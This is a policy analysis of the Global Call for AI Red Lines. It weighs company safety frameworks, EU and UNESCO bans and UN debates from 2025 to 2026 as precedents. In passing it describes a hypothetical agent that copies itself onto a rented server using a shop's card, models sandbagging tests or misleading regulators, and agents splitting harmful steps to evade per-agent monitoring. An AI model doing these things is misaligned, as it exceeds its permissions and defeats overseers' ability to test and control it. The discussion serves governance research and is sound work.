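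The companies' own complaints support this plan. Anthropic dropped its pledge because its competitors had not made the same one. OpenAI says its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it does not know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It has reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A binding rule for all developers would remove much of the reason for such exceptions.

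OpenAI has since moved closer to the campaign's position. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, have proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, as InfoCom reported on 1 December 2026. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level, and could raise the limits as confidence in safety techniques grew. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

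They also suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory of the Global Call, conceded that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Diplomats could hardly base a treaty on the measure as it stands, and defining a red line precisely is difficult even with better tools.

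California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act already requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with that law and with the EU's code of practice. It notes that it may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework, which contains the promise to halt and remains OpenAI's own internal approach. California can therefore hold a company to its published framework, but the company still decides much of what that framework says. The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still because it is voluntary.

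The main argument against treating the frameworks as a foundation is their record of revisions. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) allowed further development only of models whose risk, after safeguards, was High or lower. The 2025 version replaced this with the promise to halt until a standard existed, and in 2026 OpenAI continued some of the work anyway. The first version also set a Critical threshold for models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. OpenAI removed the whole persuasion category in 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that reasoning unconvincing. The campaign's FAQ proposes a red line on superhuman persuasion and cites no precedent for it, though OpenAI's framework would have provided one until 2025.

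These changes weaken the claim that red lines for frontier models already exist, because neither of the two best-known promises to stop held for more than about three years. They do less to weaken the case for binding thresholds and may even strengthen it, since the companies blame competition for much of their retreat and a common rule would address that. Negotiators could reuse the companies' descriptions of dangerous capabilities, which are more detailed than anything in the UNESCO or Council of Europe texts. They would have to write the other provisions themselves, including what counts as an adequate safeguard and who, other than the developer's chief executive, decides whether a model has one.

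## Whether bans on uses support limits on advanced AI

The legally binding precedents restrict how people use AI, while those that limit what a model may be able to do are promises by companies. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines want binding international rules for frontier models, so their argument depends on whether banning a use, such as social scoring, makes a limit on dangerous capabilities more likely.

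| Precedent | What it forbids | Legal force | United States and China | Finding and punishing a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, original bans | Eight uses | Binding in 27 countries | Covers their companies' business in the EU, but does not commit either government | Authorities investigate and can fine up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover |
| EU AI Act, 2026 addition | A use (making child abuse material or intimate images without consent), with a duty on providers to build in safeguards | Binding from 2 December 2026 | Same | Same |
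| UNESCO recommendation | Two uses, social scoring and mass surveillance | Voluntary | China approved it; the US was not then a member | Members report on themselves; no penalty |
| Council of Europe convention | Nothing by name; governments must consider banning some uses | Binds countries that ratify it, once it is in force | The US has only signed it; China cannot | National oversight bodies and reports to other parties; no fines |
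| US–China statement | One use, letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment | Both | No inspection or penalty |
| Scientists' Beijing statement | Behaviours and capabilities, including self-replication | None | Scientists from both, but neither government | Proposes registering models and restricting market access |
| Seoul commitments | A capability: models whose severe risks the company cannot keep below its own thresholds | Voluntary | Companies from both | Each company judges itself; no penalty |
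| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A capability: further development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Company policy | One American company | OpenAI tests its own models and its chief executive decides |

No precedent is strong in every respect, and this may be because each text won support by omitting something difficult. EU governments could accept large fines because they share a court and had exempted their armed forces. Biden and Xi could agree because neither had to accept inspections. The companies promised to limit capabilities but kept the right to judge their own compliance. If so, negotiators can't assume that a treaty with all the difficult parts would win the same support.

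### From an existing ban to a new one

The organisers don't spell out how a use ban leads to a limit on advanced systems, but the inference needs at least five steps:

1. Governments have banned some uses of AI.
2. They would also ban other things AI might do that they consider unacceptable.
3. A rule about what people do with AI can become a rule about what a system does, or is able to do.
4. Someone can tell whether a system complies before it causes harm.
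5. The United States and China would both accept the rule and could trust each other to keep it.

The EU AI Act shows that governments can ban some uses of AI, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that they would accept limits on advanced AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines FAQ describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". If so, governments have presumably started with the bans that require them to give up the least, and these are little evidence of whether they would accept a ban that requires them to give up a lot.

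The existing bans and the campaign also address mostly different subjects. The organisers report that six kinds of risk came up at every workshop they held in the campaign's first six months: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The list does not include social scoring or mass surveillance, the two uses UNESCO's members rejected by name. The EU's bans overlap with it only on mass manipulation and children's safety.

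The third step has happened only once, and only partly. The EU's 2026 ban on abusive images requires safeguards but does not limit capabilities, so a negotiator can cite it as precedent for a red line on AI behaviour but not for a limit on capabilities.

The fourth step is hard because penalties after the fact may not be enough where the stakes are high, as the World Economic Forum's *AI Red Lines* notes. An official who suspects a housing office of social scoring can wait for a complaint, read the applicants' files and fine the office, but a fine comes too late if a model has already helped someone make a pathogen.

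For the fifth step the campaign has only the Lima statement, which neither country can verify.

Bans on uses therefore support the first step of the claim of possibility and part of the third. As a foundation, they offer legal wording that negotiators could reuse. Campaigners who claim momentum can draw on a longer record, because American cities began banning face recognition well before the EU did. ARTICLE 19 (2024) reports that San Francisco passed the first such ban in 2019, followed by Berkeley, Boston and others. Some technology companies also promised to stop selling the software to public agencies until Congress regulated it.

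That was momentum, but some cities later reversed their bans, and Congress had still passed no such law when ARTICLE 19 wrote. The city bans remained limits on what officials could buy and use, not on how powerful the software could become.

### A ban on AI that copies itself

Autonomous self-replication is a favourable case for the campaign. The OECD.AI article *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests it may be easier to define than other behaviours because copying involves identifiable actions. Suppose an online shop tells an AI agent to keep its website running during a sale, without saying whether it may rent servers or copy itself. The agent finds that its server is overloaded, rents another with the shop's credit card and installs a copy of itself there.

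Negotiators would first have to decide whether the agent violated the red line. The World Economic Forum's version, that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves", probably covers what the agent did. The FAQ's version depends on "explicit human authorization", and the developer could argue that the shop gave it by ordering the agent to keep the site running. The Lima statement doesn't settle the question, because Biden and Xi didn't define "human control" either.

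A ban on AI systems copying themselves would also have to define a copy. The scientists' IDAIS statement from Beijing counts new AI systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies. Otherwise, a model could avoid the ban by altering itself slightly before copying. But this broader definition also covers AI research done by AI, where it is much harder to tell how much a human has approved. Existing bans on uses help little with this definition, although the EU AI Act defines an AI system and its provider, and its standard of reasonable and adequate safeguards could be adapted.

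The companies' work is more useful for testing than any law. CeSIA's *AI Red Lines* cites a 2024 Google DeepMind paper that created a benchmark for self-proliferation and estimated when models would be capable of it. According to the FAQ, experts thought models could reach that point as early as late 2025, and their median forecast was 2027. In the LessWrong discussion of the call, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's executive director, wrote that self-replication was possible in principle but that current systems could not do it at full scale on the internet.

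A tester could give the shop's agent an overloaded website and a payment card, and record whether it copies itself. If it does, the tester has found a breach. If it doesn't in a hundred attempts, the agent might still do so on the next, or it might be deliberately underperforming, which OpenAI says it could not reliably detect in GPT-6 Astra. IDAIS anticipated this with a separate red line against systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the others. But regulators would have to enforce that line with the same tests, and such a system would use them to mislead regulators.

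Testing one agent at a time may also miss harm that several agents cause together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025) points out that this can happen even when each agent's action looks harmless. For example, one agent might rent the server, another move the files and a third start the program. Regulators would need to monitor groups of agents as well as individual models.

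The largest gap is verification between countries. IDAIS proposed registers of models and training runs. Experts at the Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025, suggested that cloud companies log and disclose large workloads, and that developers make tamper-proof statements about a system's abilities and limits before release. These measures would reveal a large training run more easily than they would reveal an extra server at one shop. Unlike a chemical stockpile, a copied file looks like any other data. CeSIA's list of open research questions includes how to verify compliance without exposing companies' secrets or weakening security.

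The EU's inspection powers and fines offer the best model for enforcement. In the FAQ, the organisers propose adding national licences, compulsory audits and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. These measures would work well against a developer who sold an agent that had failed its tests. They would be less effective against a copy already running on a server abroad, and CeSIA lists what governments should do once a red line has been crossed as one of the questions it wants answered. Governments adopting the EU model would also have to drop its exclusion for work before release.

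### Objections and the organisers' replies

The LessWrong user habryka objected that the call does not say where the lines are, which habryka saw as the central question. In a longer comment there, a critic argued that the FAQ's examples read like ordinary targets for regulation. The critic said that a red line needs a clear threshold that triggers drastic action, and that self-replication has none because models just keep improving on the relevant tests. The critic also invented three bad red lines in the same style, against AI that threatens jobs, spreads inaccuracies or takes water from towns short of it, and asked how the campaign's red lines differed.

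This objection also weakens the precedent argument. If almost any restriction counts as a red line, almost any AI law can be cited as a precedent, so a long list of precedents does little to support the argument.

Segerie replied that the organisers had deliberately kept the call broad because including a specific red line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team was unsure how to word one, and he thought some versions would have done more harm than good. The FAQ likewise leaves definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". Segerie also defended arbitrary thresholds. Nuclear and aviation regulators accept a certain probability of catastrophe, he argued, and although that number could have been ten times higher or lower, the industry still needs one. A treaty could leave the technical details to an expert body that updates them as the science changes.

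He is right that a threshold can be arbitrary and still useful, as speed limits are. His defence of the broad wording is harder to reconcile with the claim that red lines already exist. If naming one specific line would have broken up a coalition of volunteers, governments with armies and AI industries to protect are unlikely to agree on specific wording more easily.

The campaigners raise two of the most serious difficulties themselves. In the OECD.AI article, they admit that "power-seeking" is hard to separate from the ordinary pursuit of a goal. They suggest defining it as an action that substantially increases the system's ability to achieve goals in future. That definition might catch an agent that only asks for a faster computer. In the World Economic Forum article, Stuart Russell and eight colleagues concede that help with weapons of mass destruction is difficult to define, because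 effective advice depends on what the user intends and already knows.

The other difficulty is proving that a system is safe, which the campaigners doubt today's developers could do. Nobody can trace why a model gives a particular answer, and users keep finding prompts that get around its safeguards. The campaigners reply that the required level of safety should depend on what people need protection from. A nuclear regulator can demand a very low failure rate before anyone knows how to build a reactor that meets it, and a developer who can't meet that rate has to start again.

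That position is coherent and may be correct for an irreversible danger. It also requires far more than any existing ban, including the EU's rule on abusive images. If the campaigners are right about current models, a strict requirement of proof would keep many of those models off the market, and no government in the table has agreed to anything like that.

ARTICLE 19 explains why governments resist even modest bans. Its evidence comes mostly from face recognition, but much of it probably applies to frontier models:

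- Ministers like to be associated with innovation and modernisation, and the public tends to accept surveillance presented as protection from crime.
- States that have already invested in a technology are harder to persuade. Campaigners often learn about it only after officials have started using it.
- Exemptions for national security or public safety can leave a ban with little effect.
- An explicit demand for a ban can backfire, either by ending the conversation or by prompting a law that permits the technology.

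For these reasons, ARTICLE 19 suggests that a moratorium is sometimes a better first request than a permanent ban, because it gives people time to debate the technology. ARTICLE 19 also considers court rulings and company promises useful steps towards legislation. This view supports the Global Call's use of incomplete precedents, if campaigners present them as steps.

Marc Rotenberg, who signed the Global Call, defends the precedents more directly. In the abstract of an IEEE talk, *AI and the Global Call for Red Lines*, he argues that well-defined red lines protect rights, tell developers clearly what is forbidden and leave room for innovation within the limits. The argument holds for some EU bans, such as the one on scraping faces from the internet, which a company can follow without much legal advice. It is weaker for social scoring, where whether a practice is banned may depend on a judgement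 about proportionality. Rotenberg also counts the Council of Europe convention among the frameworks that set "concrete prohibitions", but the convention contains none.

### What experts at the Athens Roundtable concluded

The Future Society, one of the call's organisers, tried to move from general support to specific red lines at the seventh Athens Roundtable, held in London on 4 December 2025. Its *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) lists the OECD and UNESCO as partners. A closed session on red lines brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff of frontier AI companies and national AI safety institutes. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the experts worked in facilitated groups. They first identified risks that nobody should permit, then considered whether a red line against each would be clear, measurable and politically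 feasible. The organisers transcribed and anonymised the discussion before analysing it.

The participants did not score or rank the proposals. The results are a list of ideas that gained notable support, with the obstacles people raised:

| Subject | One red line they discussed | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and children's safety | No deployment of systems with superhuman powers of persuasion | Proving that AI caused a psychological harm; children's right to information; company lobbying |
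| Loss of control | No system may update its own weights autonomously in real time | Arbitrary thresholds; tests that miss hidden goals; national security exemptions; the need for US–China coordination |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No answers that help malicious actors develop them | Rivalry between major powers; the military value of such weapons |
| Cyberattacks | No deployment of models able to communicate covertly | None listed separately |
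| Critical infrastructure | AI may recommend actions but not carry them out without a human | The economic cost of adopting AI slowly |
| Autonomous weapons | No attack on a person without human confirmation | Military rivalry; humans who approve decisions without really reviewing them; stalemate at the UN |
| Human rights and justice | No AI decisions on criminal sentences | Trade secrecy; non-democratic governments; weak enforcement |

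Self-replication appears in the record only as a risk. The experts' closest proposals were to deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and to large financial or cloud computing services. An inspector could check these rules more easily than a model's intentions, because they govern how developers set up a system. But the experts doubted the restrictions would hold, since a capable model might find a security flaw or persuade someone to give it access.

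A campaign organiser chose the participants and wrote the summary, so the session cannot show how sceptics would have judged the proposals. The session is more informative where the experts disagreed with the campaign's plan. They broadly thought that governments would avoid binding international limits for now, and that gradual alignment through existing coalitions, purchasing rules and national laws was more realistic than waiting for an ambitious treaty. They also strongly agreed that independent evaluators should test models before release, and many feared that red lines would be only symbolic without technical verification.

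The experts were most hopeful about limits related to weapons of mass destruction. They proposed using court cases to extend the biological, chemical and nuclear weapons treaties to AI, and several wanted to avoid negotiating a new treaty that might be weaker than the existing ones. The FAQ's organisers have since pointed to a related effort by the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban, which began listing ways people might misuse AI in its field in March 2026. For loss of control, the experts suggested that regulators start by measuring whether companies keep their own safety promises. Both proposals built on precedents more closely related to the danger than bans on social scoring or face recognition are.

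## What governments said at the United Nations in September 2025

The organisers presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, and governments had their first chance to respond to the precedent argument at the UN later that week. The Security Council held an open debate on AI on 24 September. On 25 September the General Assembly launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all UN members.

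A government that accepted the precedent argument would have cited an existing AI ban as a reason for a new one, while one that rejected it might have called the existing bans bad rules or complained that the wrong countries had written them. If a government opposed global AI rules without mentioning the bans, that would reveal little about what it thought of them as precedents.

### What Bengio told the Security Council

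South Korea held the Council's presidency that month and had submitted a concept paper for the debate four days before the call was launched. South Korea wanted governments to discuss the benefits and risks of AI, describe how they use it responsibly, and consider what the Council could do. The paper did not list prohibitions among the debate's aims.

Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the call, spoke by video link before any government. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (United Nations, 2025), the automatic transcript of the meeting, is not an official record, but it leaves little doubt about the substance of his speech. Bengio described how quickly AI was becoming more capable, briefly mentioned three risks (the concentration of power, malicious use and the loss of human control), and called for more research on safe AI. He referred to the call in one sentence, saying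 that some 200 experts, former heads of state and Nobel laureates had joined that week in supporting international red lines.

He argued that countries that distrust each other need agreements they can verify, and that AI needs verification technology just as nuclear agreements did. This was probably a better use of his time than citing precedents, since the existing ones lack verification. But he did not say that red lines already exist, and he cited no AI ban, so the 26 governments that spoke that afternoon had heard the campaign's demand but not its argument that existing bans are a precedent.

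None of them used the term "red lines". Nataša Pirc Musar, the president of Slovenia, replied to two of Bengio's other points, on transparency and the lack of trust between countries. The absence of the term is weak evidence of what governments thought of the call, because officials had probably drafted most of the speeches before they had time to study the call.

### Existing AI rules in the debate

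The debate continued on 25 September. The table covers all the speakers on the first day and the first 21 on the second.

| What they raised | 24 September | 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| AI red lines, by that name | Bengio | Guatemala |
| An existing AI law or treaty | France, Montenegro | European Council, Lithuania |
| Agreements in other fields, as a model or legal basis | Secretary-General Guterres, Algeria, Greece, Morocco | Costa Rica, Singapore, Ukraine |
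| A legal ban or moratorium on autonomous weapons | Guterres, Liechtenstein, Portugal | Bulgaria, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala, Holy See, Maldives |
| Other new prohibitions | Pakistan, Sierra Leone | Guatemala |
| Objections to international control or to existing rules | Russia, United States | None as direct, though India warned against stigmatising technologies |

France told the Council that it was implementing the European AI regulation "governing high risk uses". High-risk systems are legal under the AI Act, and the French delegate did not mention the Act's bans, which had applied in France for more than seven months. Montenegro said it would try to align its first national AI strategy with the Act because it expects to join the EU. Candidate countries have to adopt EU law anyway, so this is not evidence that the bans had persuaded Montenegro.

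Sierra Leone came closest that day to citing an existing limit. Its foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, recalled the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which he said emphasises that nobody should use AI to undermine peace or repress human rights. He later asked for an "outright prohibition" on using tools with generative AI against civilians and civilian infrastructure. He did not connect the two, though citing the resolution as precedent for the ban would have been a version of the campaign's argument. The laws of war already forbid deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon, so his ban would mostly have restated that rule for generative AI.

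António Costa, the president of the European Council, went further the next day. The United Nations' transcript of the resumed sitting, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, records him describing the AI Act as the foundation of the world's first comprehensive framework for reliable AI and calling for "the same ambition at international level". He used an existing law as a model for a global one, as the campaigners want governments to do. But he referred to the framework as a whole. Most of the Act sets duties for AI systems that it permits, and a government could match its ambition without banning anything. Costa was also speaking for countries that have already accepted the Act.

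Lithuania promoted the Council of Europe's AI convention, calling it the Vilnius Convention after the city where it opened for signature. Lithuania's representative praised the treaty for putting human dignity, equality and the rule of law first, but did not claim that it prohibits anything.

Speakers hardly mentioned the precedents with the widest or most important membership. Nobody cited UNESCO's sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance. Cambodia mentioned UNESCO only to report that Cambodia had completed the organisation's AI readiness assessment. The United States and China both spoke, but neither mentioned their presidents' agreement ten months earlier on human control of nuclear weapons. Guterres stated the same principle, that humans and not machines must decide on any use of nuclear weapons, but did not cite the agreement.

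### The American refusal

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in the debate, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". Sources differ on his next words. The automatic transcript and a United Nations press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, have "in global governance of AI", while Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* has "and global governance of AI". In the Axios version, he rejected global governance itself, not just centralized control within it.

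The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interpreted Kratsios's remarks in the broader sense. Its *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the United States as strongly opposed to all multilateral initiatives on AI governance. But Kratsios left some room for agreements between governments when he said that the way forward lay partly in the "prudence and cooperation of statesmen". A direct deal with China would fit that description better than a UN treaty.

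Kratsios rejected global control without mentioning the Global Call or any AI ban, so he did not address the precedent argument. Precedents can show that governments are able to agree on limits, but he objected to international bodies imposing them, so more precedents would probably not have changed his mind. He argued that broad over-regulation stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations he considered dangers to progress.

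Kratsios did warn that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and reinforce systems of political control and social engineering, which is close to the campaigners' worries about mass surveillance and social scoring. He cited the privacy and civil liberties protections in American law as the safeguard for the country's own national security systems. A government can disapprove of social scoring and, without contradicting itself, refuse to let the UN forbid it.

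The speech also undermines one of the FAQ's precedents. Kratsios presented America's AI Action Plan as the basis of the administration's policy. The organisers cite the same plan to show that they are not starting from scratch. According to CSIS, the plan says that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values. It also lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies as a policy action. The organisers are right that the plan supports evaluating AI systems, but it opposes much of the international rule-making that the campaign needs.

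The United States made this change despite its earlier commitments. In President Trump's first term it endorsed the OECD's AI principles and helped found the Global Partnership on AI, and under President Biden it signed the Council of Europe convention. In February 2025 the second Trump administration declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, though CSIS notes that officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance. Diplomats assessing whether the United States will keep to a red line have reason to consider this record as well as the texts.

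### Russia's objection to the existing rules

Russia came closer than the United States to rejecting the precedents themselves. Its representative complained that Western states were holding summits on AI without most developing countries, and named the meetings at Bletchley in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. The representative said the documents from these meetings "cannot serve as a foundation for future work". Seoul hosted two AI summits in 2024, and the speech does not make clear which one Russia meant. One was on military uses. At the other, companies made the commitments that the campaign wants to turn into shared thresholds.

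Russia then argued that some countries were imposing a regulatory system that "explicitly divides AI applications into good and bad". It asked who would decide which uses are responsible, and answered that a small group of countries would decide for everyone else.

Taken literally, Russia's objection would rule out every prohibition, because any red line separates acceptable AI from unacceptable AI. But Russia mainly objected to who would draw the line. It supported a coordinating role for the UN and wanted universal agreements in which states take the lead and respect each other's sovereignty. The campaigners could reply that they also want a worldwide agreement, and that Russia was a member of UNESCO when it adopted its recommendation by acclamation. With Russia, the sentence in UNESCO's voluntary recommendation may be a more useful precedent than the EU's binding bans.

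Russia's later conduct suggests that it had concerns beyond the venue. It opposed that autumn's resolution on nuclear command systems in the General Assembly, where every country has a vote. It wanted the nuclear-weapon states to talk among themselves first, though they are a much smaller group than the summits it had criticised in September.

Russia also thought the Security Council was the wrong place to discuss AI. Its representative argued that Western states are over-represented there, and that the specialised bodies on autonomous weapons had not yet even agreed on terminology. But Russia took the dangers of AI more seriously than the United States did, warning that a race to outpace rivals without enough work on safety could, like the arms race, pose an existential risk to humanity.

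### China's support for a UN role

Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, said AI should remain under human control and countries should prevent the emergence of lethal weapons that operate without human intervention. He wanted the UN to have the central role in governing AI, with norms and technical standards based on broad consensus. He cited China's proposals, including its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and a planned global AI cooperation organisation, and promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy.

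Ma's support for global governance does not amount to accepting the precedent argument. He cited no existing ban and, apart from autonomous weapons, did not say which uses or capabilities China would agree to prohibit. Requiring consensus also lets any government, including China's, block a limit it dislikes.

Part of his speech was aimed at American export controls. He condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to the US policy of guarding a few technologies closely, and warned against stretching the idea of national security too far. CSIS interprets China's support for UN governance as an attempt to weaken American leadership in AI and gain influence as Washington withdraws. If so, China might object to some ways of enforcing a red line, such as the market restrictions proposed in the scientists' Beijing statement, which a Chinese official could see as similar to US export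 controls.

### Nuclear weapons, aircraft and other comparisons

Guterres, who does not speak for any government, made the campaign's most general argument. He told the Council that the world had met the challenge of destabilising technologies "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety" by agreeing rules and building institutions. He did not present these as examples of bans. Aviation regulators license aircraft that pass their tests, which is closer to the safety case the campaigners want from developers than to a ban on a particular use.

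Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the Greek prime minister, similarly recalled that earlier generations had created institutions to govern nuclear energy and nuclear weapons, and concluded that AI needs new mechanisms too. But he also supported continued military development, arguing that responsible countries had to invest in defensive AI because malign actors were racing ahead.

Morocco offered a precedent that is not on the FAQ's list of treaties. Its representative suggested that the Council might treat dangerous AI capabilities in the hands of terrorists much as it treated weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540. That resolution, adopted in 2004, obliges all states to keep such weapons away from non-state actors. A similar resolution on AI would bind every UN member without each having to ratify a treaty, but it would do less about the systems that governments and authorised companies build,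 which are the campaign's main concern.

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, gave a reason these comparisons may fail. He accepted that treaties and other regimes had helped to counter the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but said such weapons are hard to acquire and transfer, whereas AI "has no physical borders". He still wanted global rules on AI in weapons, and quoted President Volodymyr Zelensky, who had called them as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

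Costa Rica made a more practical proposal to examine the risks of AI at the next review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That would extend an existing agreement to a new danger, an approach several experts at the Athens Roundtable later preferred.

### Requests for new prohibitions

Most governments that wanted a new ban wanted one on autonomous weapons. Guterres repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban lethal weapons that operate without human control, and Portugal strongly supported it. Liechtenstein urged governments to work harder towards a prohibition. On the second day the Holy See asked for an immediate moratorium, and Ecuador asked for a treaty banning weapons that decide on life and death by themselves. Bulgaria favoured prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others. France also said that no machine should make life-and-death decisions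 without human control, but it wanted the existing expert talks to continue beyond 2026.

The FAQ cites no precedent for some subjects, including autonomous weapons, and the EU's bans exclude military systems. Governments were therefore most willing to call for a prohibition where the campaign had no earlier AI ban to cite. They cited the laws of war, accountability and the belief that humans must answer for killing. This suggests that governments can support a new AI ban without an existing one as precedent, at least when the harm is easy to picture.

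Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, asked for a ban on AI applications without meaningful human control. He said the recent conflict with India was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous loitering munitions against another, and warned that AI leaves less time for diplomacy. Despite this broad proposal, Pakistan abstained on the nuclear command resolution that autumn.

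The governments that spoke most vividly about frontier AI did not necessarily want to ban anything. David Lammy, the British deputy prime minister, told the Council that superintelligence was on the horizon and that AI could give malign actors access to new chemical and biological weapons. He then said the only way forward was "resilience", meaning learning to use the tools and embedding them safely in society. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea wanted common global norms but thought it unrealistic to try to reverse technological progress "like the Luddites".

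The exception was Guatemala, whose foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, proposed on 25 September that the Security Council consider red lines for AI development that threatens international peace and security. He named recursive self-improvement (AI systems repeatedly making themselves more capable), autonomous replication, and help in creating weapons of mass destruction. All three are among the FAQ's examples of limits on AI behaviour.

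Three days after the launch, a government had used the campaign's term and proposed several of the campaign's limits with the least precedent. This is good evidence that the campaign's aims could win a government's support. It doesn't strengthen the precedent argument, because Martínez cited no AI ban, company threshold or scientists' statement to support the limits. He did note that humanitarian law prohibits certain weapons, and that states had already affirmed that international law applies to military AI.

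His choice of forum was ambitious. The Security Council can bind every UN member, so a red line adopted there would not depend on each country joining a treaty. But any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Two of them are the United States, which had just rejected centralised control by international bodies, and Russia, which had argued that the Council should leave much of the subject to others.

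### The launch of the Global Dialogue

Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, reports that delegates at the General Assembly's meeting on 25 September discussed the social, economic and scientific effects of AI, including new medicines, misinformation and threats to human rights, but not its military uses. The discussion therefore did not cover two of the FAQ's examples of red lines, on nuclear command and autonomous weapons, or the US–China statement.

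The Assembly had created the dialogue by consensus in August, after months of negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. Guterres said it should help build safe systems grounded in international law, make different countries' rules work together, and encourage open innovation. None of these goals commits governments to prohibit anything, though making rules work together could eventually spread an existing ban from one country to another. It could equally mean removing differences that are inconvenient for trade.

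The United States was absent from the launch, according to CSIS. China argued that every country needed to be included, or AI governance would become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China group of developing countries, asked for the dialogue to reduce gaps in infrastructure and skills. Many of these governments saw too little access to AI as the urgent problem. Campaigners who want their votes may need to explain why limiting the most advanced models would not widen the gap.

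American companies attended even though the US government did not. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke about private investment in AI infrastructure. Meta encouraged other countries to follow America's AI Action Plan.

In their accounts of the launch, neither CSIS nor Klare describes a government citing an existing AI ban as a reason for a new one. Both cover only a few of the speeches, so a delegate may have done so in a speech they left out. CSIS called the resolution behind the dialogue a "minimum common denominator" that reflected continuing disagreements about substance. It concluded that the American refusal made the dialogue much less relevant in the near term.

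Officials did discuss red lines outside the formal meetings in New York that week. AI Safety Connect, a side event, was meant to start a discussion of what global red lines should look like. Axios lists policymakers from Finland, Singapore and India among the panelists, as well as participants from AI safety institutes in Canada, China and Singapore. Taking part did not commit their governments to anything. No American official spoke, and Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the event, said he wanted the US government to be more publicly supportive.

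### Lawmakers who signed the call

Two members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act endorsed the Global Call. Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist, had helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the Act and was co-chair of its working group on AI. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, had worked on the Act for his political group.

Armangau reports in *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders* that the signatories welcomed the EU's legislation but warned that a patchwork of national and EU rules would not be enough for a technology that crosses borders. She attributes this view to the signatories as a group and quotes neither lawmaker, so the lawmakers' own reasons may have been different.

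Their support is still relevant to the precedent argument, because both men know what it took to pass a list of banned uses, including the exceptions that governments insisted on, and they signed a call for a worldwide version anyway. A sceptic could point out that they had good reason to want other countries to adopt rules like the ones they helped to write. And if EU law is not enough by itself, it is a precedent for only part of what the call demands.

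The signatories' timetable was also more modest than the call's demand for an agreement by the end of 2026. Armangau writes that they hoped a General Assembly resolution could be initiated by then and treaty negotiations could start. Such a resolution needs a majority, so the United States could not block it alone, but it would not be binding.

Benifei and Lagodinsky had worked on the EU's AI Act and signed the call, but they could not commit their governments or the EU to either step. Three days after the launch, Costa spoke in the Security Council and asked the world to match the Act's ambition, but he did not mention the call.

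## What governments did with the call in 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines gave governments fifteen months, from its launch in September 2025 to the end of 2026, to agree on things AI must never do. In the Global Call for AI Red Lines FAQ, the organisers suggested how they might get there:

1. A group of willing countries would put red lines on the agendas of the G7, the G20 and BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China.
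2. The UN's new scientific panel on AI would publish a brief on which red lines scientists consider clear and verifiable.
3. Governments would endorse a first set at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.
4. The UN Global Dialogue would consult scientists, companies and civil society, and summarise the results in an outcome document in Geneva in July.
5. By the end of the year, states would either initiate a General Assembly resolution that welcomed the red lines and invited negotiations, or issue a joint ministerial statement launching talks on a binding treaty.

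Governments paid much more attention to AI safety in 2026. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in September, compared with three in 2017 (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). But they mostly asked for testing, common standards and independent oversight. The few who wanted a ban were mostly concerned with autonomous weapons or children's safety.

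### The American refusal in New York and Delhi

The plan's timetable failed almost immediately. Governments in Delhi were supposed to build on the scientific panel's brief, but the General Assembly did not appoint the panel's 40 members until 12 February 2026, eight days before leaders were due to issue their statement.

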